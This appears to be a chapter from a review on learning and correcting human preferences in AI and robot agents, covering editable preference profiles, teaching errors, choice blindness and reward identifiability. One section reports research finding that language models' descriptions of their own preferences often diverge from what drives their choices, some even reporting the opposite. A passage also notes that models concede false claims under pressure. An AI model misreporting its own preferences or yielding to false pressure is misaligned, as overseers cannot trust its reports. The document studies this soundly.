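Preference models usually represent an option as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from text. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A linear reward function could give each number a weight, but nobody could interpret the weights, and a few dozen choices from one person could not determine them. Options also differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, but a standard model treats a preference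 for names early in the alphabet as equally plausible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model's common sense to narrow down the possible reasons.

1. **Sample pairs.** The method draws pairs of options from a collection, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. **Collect reasons.** A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. **Group the reasons.** A language model condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. One dimension for films is emotional depth, which runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional".
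4. **Score the options.** The language model compares pairs of options on one dimension at a time, and the method converts its verdicts into a score for each option.
5. **Find a direction.** For each dimension, a regression finds the weighted combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicts these scores. The combination is a direction in the embedding space, and it can score new options without the language model.

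A person's reward function then needs only one weight per dimension. If u lists the differences between two options on each dimension and θ lists the weights, the noisily rational model predicts that the person will choose the first option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · u)).

After each choice, the system shows the three dimensions on which the options differed most and what the choice seems to imply about each. In one version, the person keeps or removes each inference. In the other, they can move it to a different level on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The system averages these responses into a second set of weights, θ̄, and then looks for the θ that minimises

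−Σ log P(observed choice) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term rewards weights that fit the person's choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. The system therefore balances an edit against the choices, much as Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot treat hand-written rewards as evidence.

Suppose the coffee robot has no candidate weightings and sees the person choose the wide route once. That route has 0.8 more clearance than the short one and 0.6 less speed. With λ = 1 and no edits, the weights come out at 0.32 for clearance and −0.24 for speed, so the robot treats speed as something the person dislikes. If a new route offered 0.3 more clearance and 0.6 more speed than the current one, the robot would score it 0.05 lower, even though it is better in both respects.

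Now the person keeps the inference about clearance and removes the one about speed, so θ̄ becomes (0.8, 0). With μ = 1, the weights become 0.55 and −0.11, and the new route scores 0.10 higher than the current one. (The real system also rounds the inferences to a few levels and rescales θ̄.) The speed weight is still negative because the original choice still affects the weights. Someone who had deleted that preference might be surprised that some of it remained.

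### What the names and the edits each contributed

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two pre-registered online experiments. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers tested how well a model predicted each choice when fitted to the others. In each experiment, about a third of participants saw no inferences, a third could keep or remove them, and a third could change their level.

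| Comparison | Gain on moral dilemmas (percentage points) | Gain on films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with random directions | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences, compared with named dimensions alone | 4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Changing the level, compared with named dimensions alone | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Random directions are a weak baseline, so the researchers also compared the named dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the options vary most, whether or not those directions have a clear meaning. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these unnamed directions on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so people can have readable dimensions without losing accuracy.

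The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and less as it got more. The gains also depend on μ. The researchers selected the settings used in the table afterwards by cross-validation, which tests each setting on people whose data was not used to select it. On dilemmas, the best values of μ were mostly between 0.01 and 1, but the live system had used 2. A designer who wanted these gains in a new domain would need a pilot study to find the right setting.

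In every group, participants on average preferred the summary from the model that used their edits to the one from the model that ignored them. This included the people who kept or removed inferences about films, even though their edits had not improved the predictions. They may have liked seeing their own edits in the summary. A designer who measured only satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that those edits improved the predictions.

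### A conversation as the reward function

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' system, people can adjust the listed dimensions but not add new ones. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a method without a list, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, in which a person teaches a value such as respectfulness by talking about examples.

The system sorts examples of an agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the person a typical example from each. The person says whether the behaviour is respectful and why. A language model then generates a hypothesis about which features the person is using and suggests others they might consider. The person explains which of these features matter. If this changes their view of what is respectful, they revise their answers.

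Next, the system looks for cases it cannot classify. A language model reads the conversation and gives each new example a probability of being respectful, p₁, and of being disrespectful, p₀. Its uncertainty is 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The system asks about the most uncertain example and adds the answer to the conversation. The finished reward function consists of the language model and the whole conversation, and it labels any new behaviour as respectful or not.

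Blair and colleagues tested the method in two studies, using GPT-3.5. In the first, 21 people taught the system what counted as respectful behaviour in a grid world where agents pick apples and each agent owns an orchard. In the second, 9 people taught it how a self-driving car should choose between harming different groups. The comparison system used examples and explanations but no hypotheses or alternatives. The researchers also trained small neural networks on 30 labelled examples per person, while the dialogue used four examples in the first study and six in the second.

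| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with hypotheses and alternatives | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

Participants disagreed more about respect than about the driving dilemmas. They used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set, which explains why a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. On the driving dilemmas, ordinary training on labelled examples was clearly better. Blair and colleagues credit the gain over the simpler system to reflection, but the full dialogue also gave the language model more text about what each person wanted, and the studies do not separate the two effects.

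Seven of the 21 people in the first study went back to revise their answers after seeing the hypothesis, as did one of the nine in the second. Participants could revise only once. Some participants said the suggestions had changed their definition of respect.

A person who approves the hypothesis has not approved the reward function, because the language model also receives the rest of the conversation as input, and nothing shows how much it relies on each part.

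### Editable profiles in use

The largest system of this kind is a recommender at Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram and Facebook infer a list of interests, such as "Reality TV", from a user's activity and let the user add or suppress entries. A language model proposes the interests, and the system shows only those it can trace to at least three events in the user's history. It stores the user's edits separately from its own inferences and gives the edits priority, so later inferences cannot restore an interest the user has removed.

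In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. For 41% of the entries they rejected, they said they had viewed the content without being interested in it. Another 29% were passing interests. Checking an inference against the user's history cannot catch these mistakes, because the user did watch the videos.

Edits changed what people saw. Among users who watched more than ten videos after adding interests, an average of 79.6% of each user's added interests led to a matching video that day. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system with some or all of the components that handle added interests switched off. With all of them off, this same-day rate fell by 33.5 percentage points.

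The researchers removed the parts one after another. The ranking boost for matching videos accounted for 8.7 points, the reserved places near the top accounted for 11.1, and the separate search for matching videos accounted for 13.7. Removing the parts in a different order might have divided the total differently. The search matters because a ranking system can only reorder videos that have already been found.

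The existing filter did not fully block interests that users had removed. In another randomised test, demoting similar content as well reduced the same-day reappearance of these interests by 11.8% compared with the filter alone. It is unclear how much people enjoyed the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of videos that matched an added interest and 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them.

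In another recommender, proposed by Ramos and colleagues in 2024, a language model summarises a person's reviews in a paragraph, which the person can then correct. A second model reads the paragraph and predicts how the person would rate each item. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, confirmed that the predictions were competitive in accuracy. They also tested the edits and found that a user can change the paragraph and still receive the same recommendations.

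The researchers changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers and predicted ratings for 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 for crime films and 0.059 for romances, and the difference was not significant. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%. The researchers then altered the model's internal representation of the profile directly. This raised a simple classifier's estimate, based on that representation, of the probability that the profile described a crime fan from 6% to 100%, but the average rank of the crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places.

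Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to the model's training data. The data contained only items that people had chosen and rated, so it included no mismatches between a person and an item. The model could predict most ratings from how generous the person was and how good the item was. When they mixed one film a user had liked with 99 the user had never rated, the model that read profiles and film descriptions ranked the liked film no better than chance. A conventional recommender trained to rank items placed it above about 81% of the others. They have not yet trained the profile-reading model to rank, which would test their explanation.

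A person using this recommender could read an accurate profile, correct it and see the predicted ratings change, but still have no influence over which films came first. Tests should therefore check that an edit changes the output more for the items it concerns than for other items, not just that the output changes.

The third system, MyScholarQA, helps researchers search the scientific literature (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*). It reads papers that a user has selected and writes statements about the user's knowledge, style, audience and opinions. Each statement cites the papers it is based on, and the user can edit it or switch it off. The system then proposes ways to tailor a report, and the user can change these proposals too.

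Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used it. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the items they judged, including profile statements, proposed actions and parts of the reports. Of the profile statements they disliked, 28% used terms or details that did not fit their field, and 18% applied something true of a few papers to all their work. In earlier automated tests with simulated users, a language model had rated 97% of the profile statements as consistent with the papers. Four language models also predicted which outputs the participants would like, but none did better than always giving the more common answer.

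The interviews measured satisfaction, so they do not establish how much editing the profile changed the reports. Careful editing can also be slow, as reviewing the profile took about 45 minutes, half of the session.

### How many people edit

The evidence here is limited. *Semantic Commit* (2025), a study of software for updating an AI's stored knowledge, reports that four of the eight participants who had used AI tools that store memories about them actively added, edited or deleted those memories. Eight people are too few to give a reliable rate, and people who volunteer for a study of AI memory may be unusually interested in managing it.

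*PRISM-X* (2026) has a larger sample but asked people directly to make changes. The researchers showed 530 people the instructions for an ideal AI that each person had written about 22 months earlier, and invited them to edit the text until it reflected their current views. Of them, 92% agreed that the old answer still represented their preferences. The average edit was 57 characters, about the length of a short sentence, but the standard deviation was 105, so some people rewrote much more than others.

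These people were rereading their own words. A summary that an agent infers is likely to contain more mistakes, but people have to open it to find them. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoided this problem by showing three inferences after every choice, so we can't tell from their results how many people would look for a profile in a settings menu.

### Whether the stated objective drives the behaviour

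A linear robot learner that displays a clearance weight of 0.63 also uses that weight to choose its route, so the display is accurate even though a person may misunderstand it. The summaries that Wojtowicz and colleagues produce are nearly as accurate, because the system calculates them from the weights it uses to make predictions. The remaining risk is that a name such as "emotional depth" does not quite fit the direction it labels.

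A language model's description of its own preferences is not guaranteed to reflect how it makes choices. The model produces the description in the same way as any other text, and whatever leads it to choose one option over another may play no part in producing it.

To test such descriptions, researchers need models whose preferences they know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created them by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices per person but not the weights. The researchers then used the models' answers to new choices to estimate the weights they had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

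| Correlation between the weights that drove choices and the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models weren't just guessing from common sense. They had learned to describe their own weights to some extent, but with a correlation of 0.54, their reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Training on accurate reports also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For new imaginary people, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result for humans in a similar task is about 0.80.

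A model may report its preferences accurately without observing its own decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training could also have stored facts about the preferences, which the model then retrieves when asked. If those stored facts can change separately from the decision process, a user's edit to correct the agent could alter what the model reports without altering what it does.

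The ability to make the intended choices develops separately from the ability to report the preferences behind them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen3 models and measured both abilities during training. At an early checkpoint, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

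Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not recover in the same way. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation was negative, so they tended to report the opposite of what they did. The researchers cannot explain this.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues found that the learned preferences affected earlier layers in the version with accurate reports. They suspect that the parts of the network that produce descriptions can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave much more accurate reports when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40.

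The researchers then measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. This measure could eventually help to test descriptions that nobody can check against behaviour, but the two groups' scores currently overlap too much to show whether a single model's reports are accurate.

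Language models that have had no special training also describe their choices imperfectly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave language models pairs of options with four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and asked them to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a linear model to each language model's earlier choices. These linear models correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute they identified as decisive matched the one the language model named only 61% of the time.

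Part of this gap comes from the fitted model, which is an estimate and predicted the wrong choice in about a fifth of cases. Even if every match came from the cases it predicted correctly, the two would have agreed on the attribute in at most 76% of those cases. The results also ranged from 37% for one setting of GPT-5-nano to 85% for one setting of GPT-5-mini.

Another way to test a description is to check whether someone else can act on it. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, had ten models describe themselves, gave each description to other models as instructions, and compared the models' choices on 110 questions. On their scale, where 1 means identical choices, two runs of the same model scored 0.979 and unrelated models scored about 0.89. On average, the descriptions did not improve the score, whatever their length or wording. When the instructions listed the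 first model's answers instead, the score rose to between 0.955 and 0.960, so the other models could follow suitable text.

The result was different when a model's preferences came from a text. Babu and colleagues gave some models a written policy of about 150 words and asked them to describe themselves while following it. These descriptions raised other models' scores by 0.185, almost as much as the policy itself (0.198). The comparison is not quite even, because the models describing themselves could read the policy as they wrote. Still, it suggests that an assistant can describe preferences it reads from a file better than those it acquired in training.

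One weakness of an editable file is that a model may not give a written preference the weight the user intended. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested this with four language models that grade other models' answers. After the models received written grading criteria, their original judgments of the separate attributes seemed to explain their choices less well. The researchers conclude that such criteria do not give direct control over how much each attribute counts. The alternative was to keep each model's judgments of the separate attributes and set the weights outside the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which the language model scores the options and a short list of numbers, which the user can edit, determines the choice.

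## Errors people make when they teach and correct

A correction can mislead an agent even when the agent shows its estimate of the objective accurately and the person understands it. People press the wrong button, move more of a robot's arm than they meant to, overlook options, and agree with descriptions that are not quite true. How much harm these errors do depends on what the agent assumes about the person.

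### How people teach

People behave differently when they intend to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 59 people to move around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their paths.

People who were teaching favoured routes that revealed the goal early, even though any path that ends at a goal identifies it. For one goal, people could go right then up, or up then right. Going right first would also have fitted a goal in the lower right corner, so people who were teaching tended to go up first. Across two of the goals, they took the more revealing route in 1.82 out of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task (p < 0.001 for the overall difference).

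In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. People who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe tiles and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. The teachers scored about as many points (p = 0.80), since safe tiles carried no penalty. A standard reward-inference algorithm learned the true reward function better from the teachers' paths, although it assumed that they were only doing the task. But these teachers thought another person would watch them, and people may teach a robot differently.

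*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) notes that people can teach each other simple concepts by example almost optimally, but that teaching and learning are more likely to be mismatched in complex settings. One way to judge teaching is to compare it with the *teaching dimension*, the smallest number of examples from which a particular learner can learn a task. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) notes that researchers can seldom calculate this number for real tasks with novice teachers. It also notes that feedback about how the learner works can improve people's teaching.

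Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tested such feedback on a task with a known optimum. Twenty people taught a robot arm to reach a point by using a slider to reward individual movements. The learning algorithm needed at least eight rewards, so each person gave exactly eight. The ideal reward for a movement was

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

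with both lengths in millimetres and the distance measured before the movement. A robot 30 mm from the target therefore earns −18 for moving 30 mm straight to it, and also −18 for moving 30 mm directly away. Sun and colleagues describe this as counterintuitive. The algorithm works out for itself that moving away leads to lower rewards later, so a teacher who also penalises the direction counts the same harm twice.

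Half the participants practised with the ideal reward displayed next to their own. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised task and by 70% on a second task, reaching a line, for which nobody received guidance. The groups were small and the tasks similar, but the results suggest that untrained teachers fall short partly because they don't know how the learner will use their input. An agent could explain this to them.

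### Slips

A slip is a mistaken answer from someone who knows what they want. Suppose the person's true weighting is clearance-first (0.8, 0.2), but they pick the short route by mistake. The coffee robot started with three equally likely weightings. What it learns from the slip depends on β, its assumption about how reliable the person is.

| | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this slip, according to the robot's model | 7% | 0.003% |
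| Probability of the true weighting after the slip | 5% | 0.003% |
| Correct answers needed to make the true weighting the most probable | 5 | 66 |
| Correct answers needed if the robot asks about the scene with the chair | 3 | 7 |

With β = 20, the robot treats the slip as almost impossible for someone with the true weighting. Later answers about the same two routes do little to correct the mistake, because someone with balanced weights would usually prefer the wide route too. The scene with the chair helps because someone with balanced weights and someone who puts clearance first would prefer different routes there.

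Besides using a lower β, the robot can protect against slips by assuming that people answer a small fraction of questions at random. If the robot keeps β at 20 but assumes that 4% of answers are random, the true weighting still has a probability of 1.8% after the slip, and 16 correct answers about the original routes are enough to make it the most probable weighting.

Wrong answers can also do damage that the usual checks miss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on people's comparisons of pairs of AI responses, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. But swapping 10% reduced accuracy at picking the preferred response by only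 0.9 percentage points.

It also mattered which pairs had errors. In the smaller model, swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores reversed 40% of its preferences, while swapping the 30% with the clearest differences reversed 23%. People are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, though even a careless person would not get all of them wrong.

### Changes the person did not intend

When people push a robot to correct it, they often change features they meant to leave alone. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reports that Bajcsy and colleagues developed a method of updating one feature at a time for real users, who make this error. The robot puts all features on a common scale, finds the one that changed most along the corrected path, and updates only that feature's weight.

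Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, compared with 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods did equally well.

The researchers then tested both methods with 12 people and a real robot arm. In one task, the robot carried a cup at the wrong angle and too high. Updating one feature at a time brought its final weights closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). In the other task, only the height was wrong. Updating one feature at a time protected the weight for the cup's angle, which was already right, but the final path was further from the desired height than when the robot updated every weight (p < 0.001).

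In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. But they did not spend significantly less time or force on corrections. They also knew which method the robot was using, so they could adapt their pushes to it.

Updating only one feature can make the robot learn more slowly, as the coffee example shows. When the robot updated both weights, two pushes that raised clearance and lowered speed were enough to make it switch to the wide route. If it updates only clearance, two pushes bring the weights to 0.6 and 0.8, at which the routes tie at 0.78, so the person has to push a third time. The loss of speed was useful evidence here because it showed that the person would accept a slower route.

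The rule can also pick the wrong feature if an accidental change is larger than the intended one. For example, someone might accidentally tilt the cup while pulling the arm back, then push again to straighten the cup. They made two pushes but wanted only one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses such cases by considering how corrections relate instead of treating each one separately.

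### Options the person never considered

An agent can also be wrong about which options the person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

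The coffee robot can make the same mistake. Suppose a person who puts clearance first knows about the short route and a direct route, which passes over the laptop and scores 0 on clearance and 1 on speed. They demonstrate the short route because it is the safer of the two. The table shows what the robot learns with β = 5 under different assumptions about the options.

| Options the robot assumes | Probability of clearance-first | Probability of speed-first |
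|---|---|---|
| Direct and short (correct) | 38% | 28% |
| Short, middle and wide | 6% | 67% |
| Direct, short, middle and wide | 9% | 58% |

The demonstration is weak evidence of caution if the robot assumes the correct options. But if the robot assumes the options were the short, middle and wide routes, the person seems to have chosen the riskiest one available, so the robot becomes fairly confident, wrongly, that the person is not cautious.

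Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of a robot's wrong assumptions about which options a person had considered. In four simulated grids, the robot learned from demonstrations how to trade off avoiding lava against other goals. Its regret was how much worse it performed than a robot that knew exactly which options the person had considered, so a negative regret means that the wrong assumption happened to help.

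| Did the person consider the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options and others | 0.00 |
| No | All of the person's options and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's options and others | 2.06 |

In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in the worst run. This happens when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes the person had, as in the second row of the table for the coffee example. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, because a larger set is more likely to include something worse than the person's choice. In the coffee example, adding the direct route helps only a little.

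Most of these simulations used randomly selected options. The researchers also tested one realistic bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. In that grid, the best path avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the simulated person instead showed a long path through some of the lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67. None of the experiments involved real people, so it is unclear how often such errors occur in practice.

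A robot can avoid much of this problem by showing the options before the person chooses. The coffee robot could draw all the routes it is considering on the table and ask whether any are new to the person. If someone demonstrates a route the robot had treated as impossible, that shows its list is wrong, and the robot can then act cautiously.

### Whether to interpret actions as lessons

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when that assumption is wrong. In its example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who only wants to get there is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass.

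Suppose the robot gives grass an even chance of being allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. If the person was not teaching, the pragmatic robot would become certain of this wrongly on half of all walks where grass is allowed.

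Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for games in which both players receive the same reward:

pragmatic robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, literal person ≥ pragmatic robot, literal person

A literal person is only doing the task, while a pedagogic person is also trying to teach the robot. A pragmatic robot is designed for pedagogic people and is by definition their best partner. A literal robot is designed for literal people and is the best partner for them. A pedagogic person also does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. It is therefore safer for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone doing the task than to make the opposite mistake.

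The proof leaves open which robot is better when some people teach and others don't. Milli and Dragan tested this with the paths from the second experiment by Ho and colleagues. The robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions each person had in mind. As expected, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were only doing the task. But even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

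One explanation is that not everyone in the teaching group behaved as the pedagogic model predicted. It was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

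Giving the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models did not help, even though the mixture predicted people's actions much better. A model can predict behaviour well and still be poor for inferring the objective behind it. In a small example with nine observations, Milli and Dragan compare two models of the person, one of which gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does. But when the robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the objectives, the joint probability of the nine true ones is 0.125 with the better predictor and 0.148 with the worse one. The better predictor does better on behaviour that already identifies the objective and worse on ambiguous behaviour.

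Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is not the only consideration. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, even when its model of the person is wrong, and this gives the person more control over the outcome. In their block-building game, a literal robot that initially gives the low shape a probability below one third builds the tall one whatever the person does. The literal robot in the grass example is cautious for the same reason. In both cases, the person's action fits two goals, so the robot does not become certain of either.

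The block game can also include people who do not teach. Suppose a quarter of people want the low shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes. The table shows how often each robot completes the right shape if the pragmatic robot treats the person's move as a reliable signal.

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the low shape | 0% | 100% |
| Wants the tall shape and starts at the top as a signal | 100% | 100% |
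| Wants the tall shape and starts at the side or top at random | 100% | 50% |

The literal robot is right 75% of the time overall, but it always fails the people who want the low shape. The pragmatic robot is right only 62.5% of the time if nobody signals deliberately. It becomes more accurate than the literal robot when over a third of the people who want the tall shape signal deliberately. If 70% did, as Milli and Dragan estimate, it would be right about 89% of the time.

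The human data favour the literal robot, since Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test their robot with people. However, Ho and colleagues never showed participants how a robot interpreted them, so participants could not learn its convention. A literal robot seems the safer default if people can see its estimate and correct it again, which the block game does not allow. A pragmatic interpretation is more useful when the person has few ways to respond and knows that the robot will treat their action as a signal.

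Pragmatic methods usually also assume that the person knows what the robot believes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead model how the person estimates the robot's belief from its past actions. The method still fails if the person's choices are too random for the robot to tell one objective from another.

### Errors caused by the display

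People who are shown an estimate may accept it even when it is wrong. The best measured evidence comes from research on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected.

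In trials where the response people had chosen was switched with the other one, they failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four switches. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the switch praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

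If people approve wrong summaries almost as readily as correct ones, an agent learns very little from their approval. Suppose an agent gives its summary a 50% chance of being right, and people accept all correct summaries but also 91% of wrong ones. Acceptance then raises the probability only to 52%. A rejection would show that the summary was wrong, but rejections would be rare.

The real figure for preference summaries could be much lower. Participants were judging unfamiliar text, could not see the two responses side by side while explaining their choice, and may have noticed some switches without saying so. Their choices agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which suggests many comparisons were close. Wu cites earlier studies in which people noticed between a third and a half of switches when the subject was their own moral or political attitudes.

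Language models that stand in for users in experiments may not reproduce this error. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. With their original reasoning still in the conversation, nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. Tests with simulated users could therefore overestimate how often people will catch a mistaken summary. But when Wu pressured the models to change a correctly reported choice, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%.

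People can also approve a wrong summary because it matches how they like to see themselves. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people often cited quality and personalisation as reasons for wanting help with emails, but neither factor predicted which emails they wanted help with. The researchers suggest that people gave reasons that sounded professional instead of admitting that they wanted to avoid effort. Such a person might delete an accurate line from the agent's summary and keep a flattering one. An agent should therefore check edited summaries against the person's later choices, though a mismatch may also mean that the person meant to change their behaviour.

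A summary can also change the preference it describes. Wu cites experiments in which researchers switched people's choices between faces, which influenced their later choices. In others, reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that choosing an option can make people value it more, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. It also describes how wording affects choices. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate rather than the equivalent mortality rate.

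In the coffee example, if the robot tells someone with no opinion about speed that they dislike it, they might accept this and reject a fast route the next day. The robot would count the rejection as confirmation. Its estimate would match the person's choices, but partly because the robot had changed what the person wanted. Asking people to choose between nearly identical routes may carry a similar risk because their preferences between them are weak, though selecting questions by information gain mostly avoids such questions.

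A changed answer is not always an error. The people in Blair and colleagues' study who revised their answers may have thought more carefully about what they meant by respect, or they may have adopted the system's suggestion.

Wu recommends asking people to state their criteria before they commit to a choice, and checking whether their choices are consistent. An agent could similarly ask for several choices before it shows a summary, and display the evidence for each line of the summary so that the person can recognise a choice they never made. Researchers could measure how the summary influences people by asking them to make similar choices before and after reading it, and comparing them with a group that reads no summary. They could also give some people a deliberately wrong summary, and correct it afterwards, to see how often people notice the error and how far it shifts their later choices.

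## When the estimate settles, and how to test it

After enough corrections, an agent's estimate usually stops changing much. Researchers often call this convergence, but the word can also mean that the estimate has reached the person's true objective, or that it is good enough for the agent to behave as the person wants. The scouts' estimates settled about a quarter of the way through the game, with many pairs of goals still in the wrong order. The coffee robot with balanced weights had the wrong estimate for a person who put clearance first, but it took the route that person wanted until a chair got in the way.

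### Why different rewards fit the same evidence

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour cannot single out one reward function. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any evidence. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. And two reward functions may differ only on choices the person never had to make.

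Multiplying the weights is usually harmless. In the noisily rational model, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with a β of 5 predict the same choices as weights of 1.6 and 0.4 with a β of 2.5. The coffee robot cannot tell these apart, but it takes the same route with either. Adding a constant can be harmless too. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person whose lasting preferences are added to a known reward that differs from task to task. Two candidates for those preferences lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. This assumes that tasks go on indefinitely. If a task ends when the cup arrives, adding a bonus for every second would encourage the robot to take longer.

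The choices that never came up are more dangerous. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts reward functions into groups whose members a learner could not tell apart even with infinite data. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in a group leads to the same behaviour wherever the agent will work. A robot that has seen only the usual coffee scene could learn any clearance weight above 3/7, and some of those weights fail when the chair appears.

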